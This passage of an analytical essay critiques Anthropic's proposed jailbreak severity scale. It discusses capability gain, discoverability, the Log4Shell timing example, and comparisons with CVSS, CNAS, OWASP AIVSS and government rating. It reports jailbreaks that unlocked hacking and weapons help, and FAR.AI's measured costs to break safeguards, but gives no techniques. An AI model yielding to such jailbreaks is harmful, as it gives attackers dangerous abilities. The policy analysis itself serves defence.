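Adding the scores lets a high score on one axis make up for low scores on others. Suppose one jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes, while another scores 1 on all four. Both total 4, so they start at the same level, although the first gives an expert a dangerous new ability and the second gives a little help with a few tasks. This would make sense if each point multiplied the risk by the same amount. If every point tripled it, for instance, both jailbreaks would be $3^4$, or 81, times as risky as one that scored nothing. But Anthropic offers no evidence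 that a point for discoverability matters as much as a point for capability gain. Anthropic can raise a jailbreak's level, which reduces this problem but makes the result more subjective.

### The same answer at two different times

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how capability gain depends on timing. Researchers disclosed this flaw in December 2021. It affected Log4j, a component that many programs use to keep logs. Anthropic imagines that someone jailbroke a model at the time and got it to find the flaw before any other tool could. The capability gain and the severity would both have been high.

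Now suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same answer. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if the technique is public, broad and easy to use. The model's answer hasn't changed, but the tools available to everyone else have improved.

The same rule would probably put Amazon's technique at CJS-0, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. The technique might have scored quite high on other axes. Moussouris found it easy, so many people could have discovered it, though the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the output into scripts. The final rating would therefore depend almost entirely on capability gain, which Anthropic itself measured.

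Comparing a jailbroken model with other tools makes sense, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new doesn't justify withdrawing a model from the public. But it also means that a jailbreak's severity can fall even if safeguards haven't improved. In June, only selected partners could use Mythos 5, but by late autumn anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had matched it in the AI Security Institute's tests. A jailbreak that unlocked the same skills in Fable 5 would now get a lower score for capability gain, even though attackers as a group have become more capable.

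The result also depends on which tools count as available. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each to break, but Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). If a jailbroken Grok counts as an existing tool, weak safeguards at one company make jailbreaks of every other company's models look less serious. If it doesn't count, the scale exaggerates what attackers gain. A rating should therefore name the tools used in the comparison and the date, so that others can repeat the comparison later.

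### Publishing a technique raises its score

A jailbreak that a researcher reports in confidence can score 0 for discoverability. If the researcher then publishes it, it gets the full discoverability score, and its CJS level may rise even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

Rating a jailbreak as more serious when it is public is reasonable for a scale that measures immediate danger, since more people can use it. But that rating is a poor guide to how soon a developer should start on a fix. A developer that handles private reports last wastes the main advantage of an embargo. A researcher whose report gets no attention could also raise its rating by publishing it.

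A score of 0 is also optimistic, because someone else may find the technique, as another team did with Carlini's attack. A developer could avoid these problems by calculating two levels, one for the present situation and one as if the technique were already public. The first would help the developer decide whether to take emergency measures, and the second how soon to complete a fix.

Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how fast it responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems, it promises to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

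### Lessons from software

Anthropic modelled the idea on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, divides the system's measures into four groups in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. The Base group covers properties of a flaw that stay the same over time and for every user. The Threat group covers current conditions, the Environmental group covers the user's own systems, and the Supplemental group adds further information.

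Log4Shell received a 10.0, the highest possible CVSS score, according to Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?* (2021). The Base score doesn't fall as scanners improve, because CVSS rates the danger of the flaw, and a company that still runs an old version of Log4j is in just as much danger as before. CJS rates how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, so a jailbreak that finds the flaw today is CJS-0.

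CVSS also combines its measures in a more elaborate way. For version 4, its designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations into 270 groups, had experts compare the groups by severity, and used the resulting order to assign scores. The CJS draft just adds four numbers, which makes it easier to use. Experts could similarly compare a few dozen jailbreaks by severity to check whether the totals match their judgement.

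Even a carefully designed score can lead people to the wrong priorities. Resilient Cyber points out that a CVSS score doesn't show whether attackers can reach a flaw or whether anyone is exploiting it. The newsletter cites research which found that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with a decision method that considers more factors.

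Resilient Cyber expects a jailbreak scale to have the same weakness. A technique may be almost harmless in a customer service chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems. The CJS draft has no axis for what the model can access or do by itself. An outside developer that builds such an agent would have to adjust the score for this, and Resilient Cyber notes that most organisations never made such adjustments to CVSS scores.

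CNAS proposes four different axes that cover part of this gap. Universality measures how many requests and subjects a jailbreak works on, and depth measures whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task by an agent. "Unlocks" measures how dangerous the model's output then is, and diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. Depth is useful because a technique that keeps working while an agent carries out a long attack is much more dangerous than one that gets a single answer. But diffusion, like discoverability, has the drawback that publishing a technique increases it.

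### Severity beyond hacking

The CJS scale covers only hacking, and some of its rules would work badly for biological weapons. It gives the highest scores to jailbreaks that help experts. In biology, a jailbreak that helped a novice do work that once required an expert could be at least as serious. Waiting for signs of active misuse would also be riskier than in hacking, because an attacker might spend months preparing without anyone noticing, and there is no equivalent of a software patch to protect the people exposed.

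Software owners can also usually repair a flaw once it is public, whereas dangerous biological knowledge stays dangerous. A model that repeats public biological knowledge may still add little to what an attacker can already find. A biological scale would therefore still need to measure capability gain, but its lowest level shouldn't imply that the information itself is harmless.

The policy proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have government agencies set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. It draws on US biosafety levels and nuclear hazard categories, which match safeguards to the hazard at a facility. The AI levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They wouldn't rate individual jailbreaks, but they would help a government decide in advance which models are dangerous enough for a jailbreak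 to matter.

### Who should do the rating?

Anthropic has much to lose from a high rating, since a serious jailbreak can drive away customers or bring another government order. It also knows the model best and can test a technique quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers already dispute the severity of outside findings, and a common scale wouldn't stop this if the developer assigned the scores. Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software companies maintaining their own systems for scoring flaws.

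The newsletter favours having an independent body maintain the scale, and suggests the security organisation OWASP. OWASP is developing a broader system for AI flaws, AIVSS, which had reached version 0.8. The newsletter's author is a founding member of AIVSS and admits to being biased. The project's other members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and US agencies, so developers would still have a say but wouldn't control the scale alone.

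CNAS wants the government to assess how serious each jailbreak is. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try it on models from different companies and recommend a response. They could compare models more impartially than a developer could, and could authorise publication in a form that limits the danger. However, CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the Fable 5 order. A department that both rates a jailbreak and decides whether to restrict the model should have to publish its reasons, at least in general terms. Otherwise, developers will have little protection against a mistaken or political decision.

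In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system modelled on CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the system considers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum's members include OpenAI and Meta, so its proposal could bring the largest American developers closer to a common scale. But the Forum is an industry body, and developers could share a scale without agreeing on who checks the scores.

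Outside testers can already estimate one part of severity, the cost of a jailbreak, without the developer's agreement. FAR.AI's estimate doesn't depend on what a company considers dangerous, and a government can use it to compare models. It doesn't measure how much harm the jailbroken model could then do, which was the main point of dispute over Fable 5.
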